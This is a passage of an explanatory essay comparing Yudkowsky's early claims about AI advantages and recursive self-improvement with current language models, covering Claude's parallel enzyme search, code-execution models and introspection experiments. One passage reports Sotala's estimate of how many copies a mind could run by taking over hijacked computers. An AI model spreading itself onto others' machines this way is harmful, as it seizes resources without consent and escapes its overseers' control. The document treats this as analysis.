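Yudkowsky expected an AI to pass quickly through the human range partly because it would have abilities that people lack. In 1998 he called these abilities "the AI Advantage". The 2002 paper gives a longer list, alongside one of human strengths. He presented the longer list as possible advantages of minds in general, of which human minds are only one kind. As with the four scales, readers could therefore consider it without first deciding whether anyone could build such a mind.

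### The lists in the 2002 paper

Yudkowsky granted that people were generally intelligent and that the AIs of 2002 were not. People also had an enormous base of evolved machinery, years of experience, and about 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, the connections between neurons, all working in parallel. He thought that people would probably keep four advantages even over AIs on foreseeable hardware. The brain had far more computing power than any supercomputer of the time. Neurons had built-in support for operations such as completing a pattern, which a computer might need a great deal of computation to simulate. Evolution had refined the lower levels of the mind more than a programming team could. Human minds were also "proven software" that had worked for a long time.

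Existing programs had four advantages. They could repeat a task without boredom, carry out a long one without losing their place, and run through simple steps very quickly, and people could reconfigure them completely. But Yudkowsky warned that these advantages might not carry over to a real AI, which he considered no more a computer program than a human is a cell. Language models are evidence for his warning, since a model can make mistakes when it works out a long sum in words, even though the processors running it almost never get a sum wrong.

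The main list has ten possible advantages of minds in general.

| Possible advantage | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| New senses | A sense for program code, for example |
| Mixing deliberate and automatic thought | Running routine thoughts in a fast, simplified form, or writing a program to help with a thought |
| Better introspection | Perceiving and changing the workings of its own mind |
| Added hardware | Absorbing more computing power as it becomes available |
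| "Agglomerativity" | Sharing thoughts, memories and skills directly with other AIs |
| Different strengths in hardware | Exact storage, records of every step, precise arithmetic, long branching procedures |
| Massive serialism | Doing simple thinking far faster than neurons allow |
| Freedom from outdated drives | No appetites or boredom that once helped survival but now conflict with a person's goals |
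| Designs that evolution missed | Improvements that require several parts to change at once |
| Recursive self-improvement | Becoming better at improving itself |

These ten advantages overlap, so their gains can't be added together as if they were separate. Yudkowsky considered massive serialism, one of the strengths of computer hardware, important enough for its own entry, but mixing deliberate and automatic thought depends on the same serial speed.

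### Human ability plus the AI Advantage

Yudkowsky (1998) argued in *Singularity Analysis* that an AI with every human ability would already be well past human, because it would also have the strengths of a computer. He also thought the combination would be worth more than the sum of its parts. His example was the chess champion Garry Kasparov combined with Deep Blue, the computer that had beaten him in 1997. This Kasparov could wonder how to get his queen to a certain square and, a fraction of a second later, have the result of examining a million moves. If the two were more closely integrated, the dozen positions he consciously considered would be the most plausible ones five moves ahead.

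On a mailing list that September, Emmanuel Charpentier objected that the first AI would probably be a network like the brain and have mostly the same faults as people. He wanted to remove one item from the 1998 list, the ability to perform complex algorithmic tasks without mistakes. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only low-level tasks that have a complete procedure. He still thought this was a powerful advantage, because Deep Blue was stupid "far faster than any human".

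Charpentier was right about the network, but a language model can get much of the advantage by writing an ordinary program, running it and reading the output. The program is less closely integrated with the model than Yudkowsky imagined, because the million moves do not become part of how the model perceives the board. The model also has to recognise that a program would help, and write the right one.

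The 1998 claim is close to true by definition. If an AI can do everything as well as a person can, any further ability puts it ahead. This does not show that an AI will acquire every human ability before it becomes useful or powerful. Yudkowsky allowed for this in the same essay by using "human-equivalent" in a weaker sense, for an AI that has only some human abilities but whose other advantages bring it up to human level overall. Present models are closer to this description. They read and write much faster than people and know about far more subjects, which makes up for some of what they do badly.

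### Speed

The 2002 paper puts the limiting speed of a neuron at 200 signals a second, so the brain can take no more than about 200 steps in a row each second. A computer chip of the time could take billions. At two billion steps a second, the chip is ten million times as fast, so a chain of steps that takes neurons a year would take the chip about three seconds.

But a thought is rarely a single chain of steps. If each of the brain's 10<sup>14</sup> synapses carried 200 signals a second, the brain would handle 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> signals a second. Yudkowsky treated a signal as roughly equal to one arithmetic operation. A chip that did two billion of these operations a second, one after another, would run a single chain of steps ten million times faster than the brain, but it would need ten million seconds, or nearly four months, to reproduce one second of the whole brain's activity.

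The second figure is an upper limit, because most synapses are much less active than this. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's power by scaling up from the retina. He took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large and arrived at 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second. By that estimate, the chip would still need about 14 hours for one second of thought.

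Yudkowsky accepted that an AI might have to "burn" its serial speed to imitate the brain's parallelism. He claimed only that an AI's routine, uncreative thinking could be orders of magnitude faster than the rest of its thinking. He thought its full intelligence might also run substantially faster than a person's, given enough hardware or good enough optimization.

Sotala (2012) calculated in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* that a mind only 10 percent faster than another would gain more than an extra month of thinking every year.

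Chips now perform many operations at once. A single Nvidia H100, a processor widely used for AI, can do nearly 10<sup>15</sup> low-precision operations a second, which exceeds Moravec's estimate for the brain. A language model, however, needs billions of operations to produce each token (a word or fragment of a word), and it normally needs one token before it can compute the next. Its speed of reasoning therefore depends on how long a pass through the network takes, and the chip's clock speed is a poor guide to that. A company can make the passes quicker by having its chips serve fewer users at a time, but each chip then produces less text in total, so faster output costs more.

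Whole tasks also involve running programs and checking the results. In one test, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*, Anthropic's model Claude interpreted two sets of raw instrument files from a laboratory in 23 and 19 minutes, which is fast but far from ten million times as fast as a chemist. It put the purity of a compound at 96.4 percent, and the laboratory had found 96.33 percent.

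### Added hardware

People cannot add neurons to a brain at will, and a brain loses neurons as it ages. Yudkowsky compared the brain's evolution with Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the computing power that a given sum buys. In the five million years between *Australopithecus* and modern humans, the brain tripled in size relative to the body. The prefrontal area also became twice as large as one would expect in a primate with a brain of our size. Together these changes made a sixfold increase, or about 2.6 doublings. Under Moore's Law, at 18 months per doubling, computing power grows by the same factor in 3.9 years.

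An AI project might not need to wait that long. Yudkowsky pointed out that an impressive result could bring in money for a much larger computer, perhaps giving the AI hundreds of times as much power at once. At the same rate of doubling, even a hundredfold increase would otherwise take ten years.

The comparison shows how fast hardware can grow, but it gives little indication of how much intelligence the hardware would add. Yudkowsky conceded in the paper that intelligence depended more on software than on hardware. In *New report*, his summary of a later study of the subject, he wrote that better software probably accounted for most of the difference between *Australopithecus* and modern humans. If so, a sixfold increase in power without the new software would have produced much less than a human mind.

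The speedup from extra processors is also limited. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering. If a fraction *f* of a task can be divided among *n* processors and the rest cannot, the task runs 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*) times as fast as on one. With 950 processors, a task runs about 20 times as fast if 95 percent of it is divisible, and about 90 times as fast if 99 percent is. Sotala adds that extra processors can be useful even when they save no time, because they let a mind work on a larger problem or take more into account.

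Present models can use added hardware, but mostly to run other programs. Anthropic had two Claude models design binders, small proteins that latch on to a chosen target, as many drugs do. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that the models could use up to 12,500 hours of H100 time in a 48-hour session, or about 260 chips running continuously. Claude used this computing power to run existing open-source programs for designing and folding proteins, and the number of weights in the model stayed the same. With more computing power, a model can think for longer and its developer can run more copies of it, but the developer has to train a new network to give it a larger one.

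### Copying

The 2002 list has no entry for copying, though several entries imply it. One of the hardware strengths is "lossless serialization", which means turning a structure in computer memory into a string of data from which a program can rebuild it exactly. An AI that can be saved this way can also be duplicated. The entry on agglomerativity describes AIs sharing memories and skills, and mentions the option of dividing a project's hardware among several AIs.

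Yudkowsky thought it possible that no project would ever make that choice. He argued that people work in groups because one brain has limited power and nobody can build a bigger person. Six people have some advantage over one person, but much less than one person has over six chimpanzees. By that reasoning, a project might do better by putting all its hardware into a single large mind.

Sotala counted copying as a separate advantage. A child needs nine months of gestation and another two or three decades before it can do productive work, and raising it to age 18 in the United States costs between $216,000 and $252,000. A digital mind, meaning any mind that runs on a computer, could be copied quickly, and each copy would cost no more than the hardware to run it.

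Sotala estimated how many copies of itself a mind could make by taking over other people's computers, as criminals do to build networks of hijacked machines. Estimates of the size of these networks ranged from a few thousand machines to 350,000. Judging by a volunteer computing project of similar size, a network at the top of that range could do about 1.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Sotala assumed that future computers would be a hundred times as powerful and that a mind would need 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second, which gives 12,000 copies. The result depends mostly on the last figure. If a mind needed the 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second of the earlier calculation, the same network could run only six copies.

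The physicist David Deutsch saw no reason to single out AI as a revolutionary technology, since the world already has billions of humans. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a collection of such objections with replies, answers that speed, ease of copying and the ability to coordinate goals would be transformative by themselves. Deutsch's point counts against a claim based only on numbers, because a few thousand more minds would add little to billions. Copying matters more when the mind is exceptionally good at something. A company cannot hire 10,000 programmers as good as the world's best, but it could run 10,000 copies of an AI that matched the best one.

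Language models turned out to be very easy to copy, because their weights are files that any number of computers can load. Nobody has to understand the weights to copy them, whereas Sotala expected most of the other advantages to depend on minds being easy to understand and modify. Running another copy is also much simpler than training a larger model. Developers have done both, and they run many copies of the largest models at once, a choice that Yudkowsky thought they might never make.

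### Merging minds

Yudkowsky used "agglomerativity" to mean that AIs might exchange thoughts directly, without putting them into words. The distinction between a group and an individual might then turn out to be peculiar to humans. Sotala developed this into several advantages. Minds could pass on a skill as a self-contained module, so that only one of them would have to learn it. They could also join together and think as one. Copies with the same goals and no self-interest could cooperate perfectly, whereas large human groups have to spend effort keeping members from leaving the work to others.

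Copies of a language model share everything they learned in training, but what one copy learns during a task does not change their shared weights. The copy has to pass it on in writing, much as a person would. Anthropic's research tool Claude Science divides work among agents, which are language models that take many steps towards a goal by themselves, running code and using tools. According to Research & Development World, a coordinating agent starts specialist agents for particular tasks, and a reviewing agent checks citations and calculations before the user sees the results. The agents are organised like the staff of a human office, but they work faster.

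Identical copies also tend to make the same mistakes. If a thousand copies of one model agree on an answer, this is much weaker evidence than the agreement of a thousand people who worked separately. A copy that reviews another copy's work may miss the same errors.

### The 950-agent search

In September 2026, Anthropic used many copies of Claude on one problem in biology. Its announcement, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), credited the discovery to Claude, working with "only high-level direction from our scientists". The scientists had asked for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that read RNA and make the matching DNA. They supplied five examples, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), and the agents wrote their own software to search databases of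 billions of gene sequences.

About 950 agents worked in parallel for 21 hours and used some 210 million tokens, according to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA*. They found more than 200,000 enzymes, picked 3,500 for closer study and narrowed those to the 20 most promising. In viruses that infect bacteria, one agent noticed regularly spaced DNA repeats beside the gene for an unusual enzyme. The pattern resembled CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists have adapted to edit genes. The agent counted the repeats, compared the system with known ones, searched the literature and sent the scientists a report.

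Anthropic said that such an analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months. If it took three months of full-time work, or about 500 hours, the agents were about 24 times as fast. Their lead was smaller if it took only weeks. But 950 agents running for 21 hours amount to almost 20,000 agent-hours, or about ten years of full-time work for one person. An agent therefore achieved much less per hour than a scientist would have, unless many agents were idle or the search was far more thorough than a scientist's. Each agent also averaged only about 220,000 tokens, or three a second, which is roughly the pace of ordinary speech. The agents probably spent much of the time waiting for programs to run. The search was fast because many agents could examine different enzymes at once without consulting each other.

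In Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, said AI was good for searches that would leave students too tired or bored to find anything, because agents could rapidly follow a very large number of unproductive paths. Yudkowsky had listed freedom from boredom first among the advantages of ordinary programs.

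The novelty of the find is in dispute. Earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reported that Anthropic credited Claude with recognising the repeats and an additional protein as parts of one system. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had made the same discovery more than a year before. He had first come across the enzymes in 2022. The team had not published the work, but he had given Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on it. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said in a New York Times article carried by The Irish Times that many people in the field knew about these systems.

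Mestre suggested that Anthropic might have trained Claude on his material. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. Mestre told CNN that he could not show that the company had taken his work. He thought it more plausible that the scientists had brought more knowledge and direction to the search than the word "autonomous" suggested. Finkelstein noted that four of the paper's six authors were senior molecular biologists and experts in the field.

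If Mestre's preferred explanation is right, the search is weaker evidence that Claude can judge for itself what is interesting. Either way, the agents sorted through 200,000 enzymes in less than a day. It is harder to tell how much the number of agents helped, because a single agent spotted the pattern. Having more agents made it more likely that one would look in the right place, but a smaller group might have found the pattern with more time or better luck.

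A Claude model spotted a new enzyme system, and Anthropic's scientists are now trying to find out what it does. People carry out all the laboratory experiments, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, so running more copies of Claude would do little to shorten them.

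## Perceiving code and its own workings

Two of the ten advantages on Yudkowsky's 2002 list concern what an AI could know about itself. One is a built-in sense for program code, and the other is better introspection than people have. A seed AI could use both on itself, because the thoughts it observed would come from code it could also read and change.

### A sense for code

A *codic modality*, or codic cortex, would be a sense for perceiving code, as sight is for perceiving light. In *What is a codic cortex?*, Yudkowsky (2000) meant the analogy with the visual cortex to be exact. The visual cortex detects edges first and builds them up into shapes and objects. A codic cortex would detect simple features of code, then larger features made of these, and perhaps eventually a quality such as modularity, which is how cleanly a program divides into separate parts.

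He contrasted this with the way a person reads a program that plays tic-tac-toe. The person reads line by line, recalls what each line should do, and infers what the whole program does. Unless the program is very short, the person soon loses track of the code and starts reasoning from memory of what it is supposed to do. An AI with a codic cortex would take in all the code at once, up to the limits of its working memory.

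One of Yudkowsky's examples was a missing check for null pointers. A pointer holds the location of something in memory. A null pointer leads nowhere, and a program that follows one usually crashes. A codic cortex would register the missing check as the eye registers an edge. If the pointers reaching that line could never be null, it would register that too. Yudkowsky thought even this was too clear-cut to be a true perception. He suggested simulating each line on about a hundred typical inputs and a thousand random ones, to build a rough picture of what the line was doing.

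The codic cortex would perceive code, and the rest of the mind would write it. The eye detects a knife's edge as a contrast between light and dark, and the mind recognizes later that the edge is useful. In the same way, the AI would first notice the features of a program and then form a concept of what the program is, such as tic-tac-toe. It would need that concept before it could work in the other direction and write a new program to fit it. The codic cortex would display the code as the AI imagined it, much as the visual cortex takes part in imagining a scene.

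Yudkowsky did not count an optimizing compiler as a sense for code, though it analyses code in some of the same ways, just as a video game is not a visual sense though it handles some of the same shapes as the visual cortex. In his view, a sense belongs to a larger mind that forms concepts from what it perceives, and it is helpless alone. Deep Blue was not a sense for chess by this standard, because it could play on its own. It also examined positions one at a time and, as far as he understood its design, could not notice a pattern that recurred across its whole search. Kasparov had no sense for chess either, but he had an ordinary visual cortex and had formed very powerful concepts about what he saw on the board.

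The 2002 paper adds a test for choosing the features, which Yudkowsky took from the psychologist Roger Shepard's research on colour vision. The colours of natural surfaces vary in about five to seven independent ways, so an eye with three colour channels cannot tell all of them apart. But natural light varies in only three ways, and three channels are just enough to correct for it, so a surface looks the same colour at noon and at sunset. Yudkowsky concluded that a sense exists to recognise the same thing under different conditions.

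For code, Yudkowsky asked which features would let an AI perceive two programs for the Fibonacci sequence as the same piece of code. Each number is the sum of the two before it. A recursive program finds a number by calling itself to find the previous two, while an iterative program starts at the beginning and adds its way up. The two programs look and behave differently. To find the thirtieth number, the simplest recursive version makes more than 1.6 million calls, while the iterative one does 28 additions. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to see them as one algorithm in two orientations, as a person sees the same chess pawn upright and tilted.

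Mathematicians have proved that no program can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two compute the same thing. This does not rule out a codic modality, because Yudkowsky did not want one that worked on every program. Human vision likewise works on the kinds of scene people encounter but fails on random pixels. He thought a sense that handled all possible code equally well would probably be extracting the wrong information.

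He did not say which features to use. *Sensory modality for code*, a later forum post, tries to work this out from the example of a camera above a robot soccer match. The vision program reduces the picture to the positions of the ball and robots and discards details such as texture. A sense for code might similarly replace a group of instructions with a box labelled with its function, then group the boxes into larger ones. The post leaves the labelling unsolved, because separating what a piece of code does from how it does it is much harder than shortening the code.

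### The blind painter

Evolution gave people no machinery for perceiving code. Yudkowsky compared a human programmer to a blind painter who also lacks a visual cortex and has to draw a picture one pixel at a time. He blamed this limitation for the fragility of programs, which often crash because of a small mistake. An AI with a codic modality, a sense for code, would perceive directly what a programmer has to work out by reasoning, so he thought it could out-program people while still below human level overall. He expected this sense to cover a simple teaching language at first, and eventually the AI's own source code and the machine code of its processors.

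The argument is plausible because perception does save people a great deal of reasoning. They can recognise a friend's face, for example, without being able to explain how. But the builders of the codic modality would have to design a sense that they lack themselves. Yudkowsky listed three senses that an early AI might have, for billiard balls, for the board game Go and for code, and he ranked code as the hardest to build. The argument also applies best when someone has already decided what the program should do. An AI that perceived a payroll program perfectly would still not know from the code which employees the company meant to pay.

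### How language models learned to program

Language models learned to write code by predicting it like any other text. Nobody had designed a codic modality for them or tried to teach them to perceive what code does. This works because public code comes with comments, documentation and discussions that explain its purpose, and because programmers often solve similar problems.

In the later training on coding exercises, a computer runs each program against a set of tests, so the model gets credit for what its code does, regardless of how it looks. But a test result gives little information about where a program went wrong, and a program that passes its tests can still fail on other inputs.

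Meta's researchers argued in *CWM* (2025) that predicting code from left to right was not enough to master programming, a view that *Beyond the Autoregressive Horizon* (2026), a survey of models for code, repeats. They thought models should learn more directly what happens when code runs, so they trained Code World Model, a language model with 32 billion weights, on execution traces, which record the values of a program's variables after each line. *Debugging code world models* (2026) gives an example. A function takes a number *x*, sets *y* to *x* + 1 and returns *y*. If the program calls it with 3, the trace shows *x* = 3, then *y* = 4, and then the returned 4 as the value of a variable in the main program. The model sees the code and has to predict each step.

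*Code Execution with Pre-trained Language Models* (2023) describes an earlier model that also learned from traces. Meta trained Code World Model on a much larger scale, with traces from more than 120 million Python functions. The researchers got inputs for the functions from another language model and from fuzzing, which tries large numbers of automatically generated inputs. This is close to Yudkowsky's idea of running each line on typical and random inputs, except that he wanted the AI to do it whenever it looked at a program. Code World Model learns from the runs in advance and then has to predict the result from the code alone.

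The researchers also recorded three million attempts by AI agents to repair software. In almost half of them, a program had first damaged working code, for example by deleting part of a function or swapping two variables. They kept the failed attempts too, because they wanted the model to learn how a computer responds to each action, including wrong ones.

The finished model was right 94.3 percent of the time on a test of predicting the output of short Python functions. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) describes the model's line-by-line predictions as reliable. This is good evidence that the model has learned some of what code does, because the answer often doesn't appear in the function's text. Longer programs are much harder, since one wrong value usually makes everything after it wrong. If a model predicted each step correctly 99.9 percent of the time, and its errors were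 independent, it would complete 1,000 steps without a mistake only about 37 percent of the time.

*CodeAlchemy* (2026) extends the method beyond Python, with 1.3 million pairs of programs and traces in 14 languages. The researchers ran each program three times and discarded about three quarters of the files because the traces were empty or differed between runs.

Code World Model does some of what Yudkowsky wanted from a codic cortex. It can use any part of a text of up to 131,000 tokens at once, far more than a person can keep in mind. Given a description of an unwritten function, it can also predict the trace of that function running and then assemble the code from the lines in the trace. Yudkowsky had imagined an AI writing programs in much the same way, by first visualising their behaviour. But Meta's researchers presented this only as an early example. Predicting outputs is also a weaker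 ability than perceiving that two programs are the same. A model may recognise both Fibonacci programs because textbooks print them side by side, so a fair test would need pairs of programs that nobody had published.

### Introspection as Yudkowsky expected it

Yudkowsky wrote that people can reflect on their thoughts but not on their neurons. For example, they can remember a birthday party but not the hippocampus storing the memory. They also cannot observe how their minds form the core of a concept, direct attention, move from one thought to the next or strengthen a skill. He expected that an AI could observe these processes in itself and deliberately change them. Computer hardware would make this easier because it can keep an exact record of every step a program takes.

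Yudkowsky described the stages with an imaginary AI called Aisa. First, Aisa can sense when it uses a particular rule of thumb. It then notices when it tends to use the rule and with what results, so it can predict its own behaviour. Finally, it acts on this knowledge. For example, if giving one process more computing power produces useful thoughts in certain situations, Aisa does so in those situations. He thought that Aisa's model of itself would then be more than a label, and that Aisa could properly say "I" once it also treated its own future actions as things to decide, instead of only predicting them as it would another AI's.

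Even the first stage is hard to test for by talking to a language model. Models are trained on many descriptions of people examining their own thoughts, and can produce similar ones whether or not they are true of the model. Scientific American reported that when researchers asked Claude how it had solved an equation, it gave a textbook explanation that did not match its actual workings.

### Anthropic's injected concepts

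In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, checked such reports by putting a known concept into the model. As a network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations, which, unlike the weights, change with every new token. Lindsey recorded the activations when a model was about to answer a request to talk about a certain word, such as "bread". He subtracted the average activations for other words, which left a pattern that stood for bread. He could then add this pattern to the activations while the model was doing something else.

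He told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. To succeed, the model had to report an injection before mentioning the concept, and then name the concept correctly. The order mattered because the model might otherwise have inferred the injection from its own words. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and injection strength. It and the other released Claude models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The same injections did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no.

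In one failed trial, Lindsey injected the concept "ocean", and the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm. If the injection was too strong, the concept dominated the answer. The model also did much worse without an explanation of the experiment. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the concept.

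Another experiment tested whether a model could use its earlier activations without being asked to introspect. Lindsey inserted an irrelevant word into Claude's side of a conversation and then asked about it. Claude normally said that the word was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the matching concept into Claude's activations from before the word appeared, Claude was more likely to accept the word as intentional. This suggests that Claude used some trace of what it had been about to say.

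The models also had some control over their activations. Lindsey asked them to write out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The pattern for that word was stronger when he told them to think about it than when he told them not to, but it was stronger than usual in both cases. Aisa's final stage would require more, because Aisa would choose for itself what to change in order to improve its thinking.

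### What the models detect

Some later work casts doubt on whether such answers involve introspection at all. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that in small models, an injection makes "yes" more likely whatever the question. A small model can therefore seem to detect an injection when it would also have said "yes" to a question whose correct answer is "no". Lindsey's control question had ruled this out for Opus 4.1.

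*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest models whose weights are public, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection 53.9 percent of the time and Llama 31.7 percent, without false alarms. But neither named the right concept more than 14 percent of the time at any layer. About three quarters of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". The models apparently detected something unusual without identifying it, and then guessed a common, concrete word.

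The researchers' controls also showed how much Qwen's answers depended on the question. In 29 percent of trials at one of its better settings, an injection led Qwen to report that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than this, so the researchers concluded that the effect was real at those settings. At many other layers, however, Qwen was as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

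Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, asked whether the models were detecting a change to their activations or just an odd situation. They added trials in which they left the activations alone but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some topic. Two models that had passed a version of Lindsey's test often reported these trials as injections too. Even with "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, the models could not tell the two cases apart. The researchers concluded that passing the original test does not demonstrate introspection, though the models may still have it.

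They pointed out that a simple alarm could pass the test. A program that printed a warning whenever the activations became unusually large would detect many injections without representing anything about its own thoughts. They compared real introspection with *reflection* in programming languages. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective one can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. A seed AI would need something like reflection to repair itself, because an alarm might show that something had gone wrong, but the AI would also have to know which concept or process was at fault.

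*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how the open model Gemma 3 27B detects an injected concept, and found a mechanism more complicated than a simple alarm. Some features in the layers just after the injection respond to the disturbance and suppress features that would otherwise produce the answer "no". Identifying the concept relies mostly on different parts of the network, in later layers. Before its training as an assistant, the model reported injections about 40 percent of the time whether or not there had been one. The ability to tell the difference appears to come from training in which the model learns to prefer the better of two answers.

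The same researchers found that the model could detect more than it reported. Removing the pattern of activations that leads it to refuse requests raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and false alarms from zero to 7.3 percent. Training had probably taught the model to deny having thoughts or internal states, and it did the same in the experiment. Even with the pattern removed, the model both detected the injection and named the right concept in only 24.1 percent of trials.

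Models do no better on some simpler questions about themselves. A model's temperature is a setting that controls how randomly it chooses the next token. According to *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), models are no better at judging their own temperature than another model's. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), the researcher injected a state representing pain into a model. The state changed the model's behaviour, and the model could learn to name it without error. Without that training, it reported the state more often than in matched control trials in only one case, by 2.2 percentage points.

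There is better evidence that models can report a small part of their processing. In July 2026, Anthropic described a set of internal patterns in Claude that it called the "J-space". Each pattern corresponds to a word that Claude can use in its reasoning without writing it. Claude can report these words when asked and bring one to mind on request, but it is less able to report the rest of its processing. Anthropic did not design the J-space, which emerged during training.

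The patterns affect Claude's answers. The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* reports that when researchers replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" in a question about how many legs a spider has, Claude answered six instead of eight. When they suppressed the J-space, Claude still wrote fluently and answered simple questions, but could no longer summarise, compose rhymes or reason in several steps.

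If this is right, Claude's introspection has about the same limits as a person's. Claude can report some of the ideas it is working with, but a far larger volume of automatic computation lies beneath them, as Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) put it. Yudkowsky was right that a computer could record every step, but so far this has mainly helped researchers, who can copy and study all of a model's activations, while the model itself doesn't have that access as it runs.

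### Weights and source code

Yudkowsky's seed AI would improve itself by reading its source code. Programmers write source code for other programmers as well as for the computer, so they name each part after its function, explain the difficult passages and keep separate jobs in separate places. A programmer who wants to change how a program sorts a list can therefore usually find the part that sorts.

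A network's weights have no names or comments. Training adjusts all of them together, and nothing keeps each function in one part of the network. A single weight may contribute slightly to thousands of unrelated answers, and many weights may be needed to produce a single fact. Brodsky explains in *When AI models begin to notice their own thoughts* that the result is too complex for people to interpret directly.

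The model has no special access to its weights either. It uses them to process its input, but they are not part of that input, just as a person uses neurons without seeing them. A developer could give it the file of weights to read, but this would help very little. Code World Model has 32 billion weights and can read 131,000 tokens at a time. Even if each weight took only one token, the file would be about 244,000 times too long. A program could fetch any part of the file on request, but the model would still have to work out what the numbers did.

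Yudkowsky noted in 2002 that a small random change to a human-written program usually makes it crash, while a similar change to a neural network usually does little harm. He concluded that networks are easier to train than code. A training procedure can improve billions of weights in tiny steps without understanding what they mean, which is also why it produces no explanation of them. Neural networks turned out to be the easiest systems to improve automatically, but for this reason they are among the hardest to improve in the way he wanted a seed AI to improve itself.

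An AI agent could still edit weights by experiment. Researchers found a pattern in Gemma linked to refusals, removed it and measured the effect. With access to its own weights file and the right tools, an agent could do the same to a copy of itself, but it would be working from the outside, with the methods it would use on any other model.

Today, when people describe a language model as modifying itself, they usually mean that it changes the software and text around the network, including its instructions, saved notes, tools and the program that decides when to call it. These are all ordinary text or code, so the model can read them and use its programming skill to change them. Such changes can make an agent much more effective without altering its weights. For example, an agent that often fails to test its work could add a step that runs the tests automatically, and it would work better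 the next time it started.

Changing what the network has learned still requires training a new version or a successor. The model can read the training program it helps to write, but that program specifies how the weights will change, not what they will contain. Neither the model nor its developers can tell from the program exactly what the successor will be able to do, so they have to train and test it.

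## How one improvement could lead to the next

A seed AI that could read and rewrite its own code might still improve itself a few times and then stop. It would keep going only if each improvement helped it find and make enough new ones.

### Weak and strong self-improvement

In the 2002 paper, Yudkowsky compared a seed AI with two processes that had sped up over time, the evolution of the human line and the growth of human culture. In both, additions make further additions easier. New adaptations for language and intelligence increased the advantage of having more, and knowledge helps people acquire more knowledge. But the source of the improvements stays the same. Evolution itself did not improve as brains grew, and people have built up their culture with essentially the same brains. Yudkowsky called such processes *weakly self-improving*.

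In a *strongly self-improving* process, the gains also make the improver better at improving. Yudkowsky knew of no such process in nature, but a seed AI would be one.

Suppose a young AI speeds up one of its memory routines. The routine was entirely people's work before, and now it is partly the AI's. If the programmers later improve the AI's reasoning, the AI can return to the routine and perhaps improve it again. This second improvement takes no extra work from the programmers, but it may not lead to a third. Such effects will be small compared with the programmers' own work while the AI has reworked only a few small parts of itself, and will grow as it takes over more parts, and more basic ones. Yudkowsky thought an AI would need more intelligence to improve its mental abilities than to add to its expertise, and still more to improve the computational machinery underneath.

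He warned against predicting the speed of this process from the history of culture. Culture grew exponentially because an already powerful intelligence was working on it, whereas a young AI would have very little intelligence to work with. Its progress might be slower than exponential at first and faster than exponential later.

### A bottleneck and then a "snap"

In *Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky (1998) had already tried to predict how an AI's intelligence would rise. He was answering Max More, who doubted that human-level AI would lead at once to something far more intelligent. Yudkowsky's model has three quantities. *Power* is raw computing power, *efficiency* is how much intelligence the AI gets from a given amount of power, and *intelligence* depends on both. Intelligence also raises efficiency, because a smarter AI can optimize its own code better. Even with fixed power, a gain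 in intelligence can therefore raise efficiency, which raises intelligence again.

The next day, in a reply to the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that this feedback would produce sharp "snaps" separated by bottlenecks. If a gain in intelligence brings enough efficiency to support another gain, the AI improves quickly until the easy gains run out. Otherwise, it stays where it is until people improve it or give it more power.

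He expected the main bottleneck to come when the AI had optimized its code but did not yet understand its own architecture. Once it did, he expected its intelligence to rise sharply from somewhere below human level to above it, and to stop rising only when the AI was intelligent enough to develop nanotechnology.

The size of the snap would depend partly on the AI's spare computing power. If its builders were much less efficient than evolution, even a crude AI might need a hundred times the computing power of a brain. Once it learned to use that power as efficiently as a brain does, it would need only 1 percent of it to maintain its old level of intelligence. If the builders were more efficient than evolution, the AI might match a person using a tenth of a brain's power and have none to spare. It could then stall for years, possibly at human level, though Yudkowsky thought ten years was the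 upper limit.

The model has no formula for how efficiency rises with intelligence, so we can't use it to calculate where the bottlenecks lie. Yudkowsky said he was guessing. When Hanson asked him what he based his conclusions on, Yudkowsky replied, "I designed the thing and this is how I think it will work".

### When a chain of improvements runs out

The question of whether one gain supports the next can be put as simple arithmetic. Suppose each improvement triggers *k* further improvements of the same size, on average. One improvement by the programmers then leads to *k* by the AI, those lead to *k*<sup>2</sup> more, and so on. If *k* is less than 1, the total is

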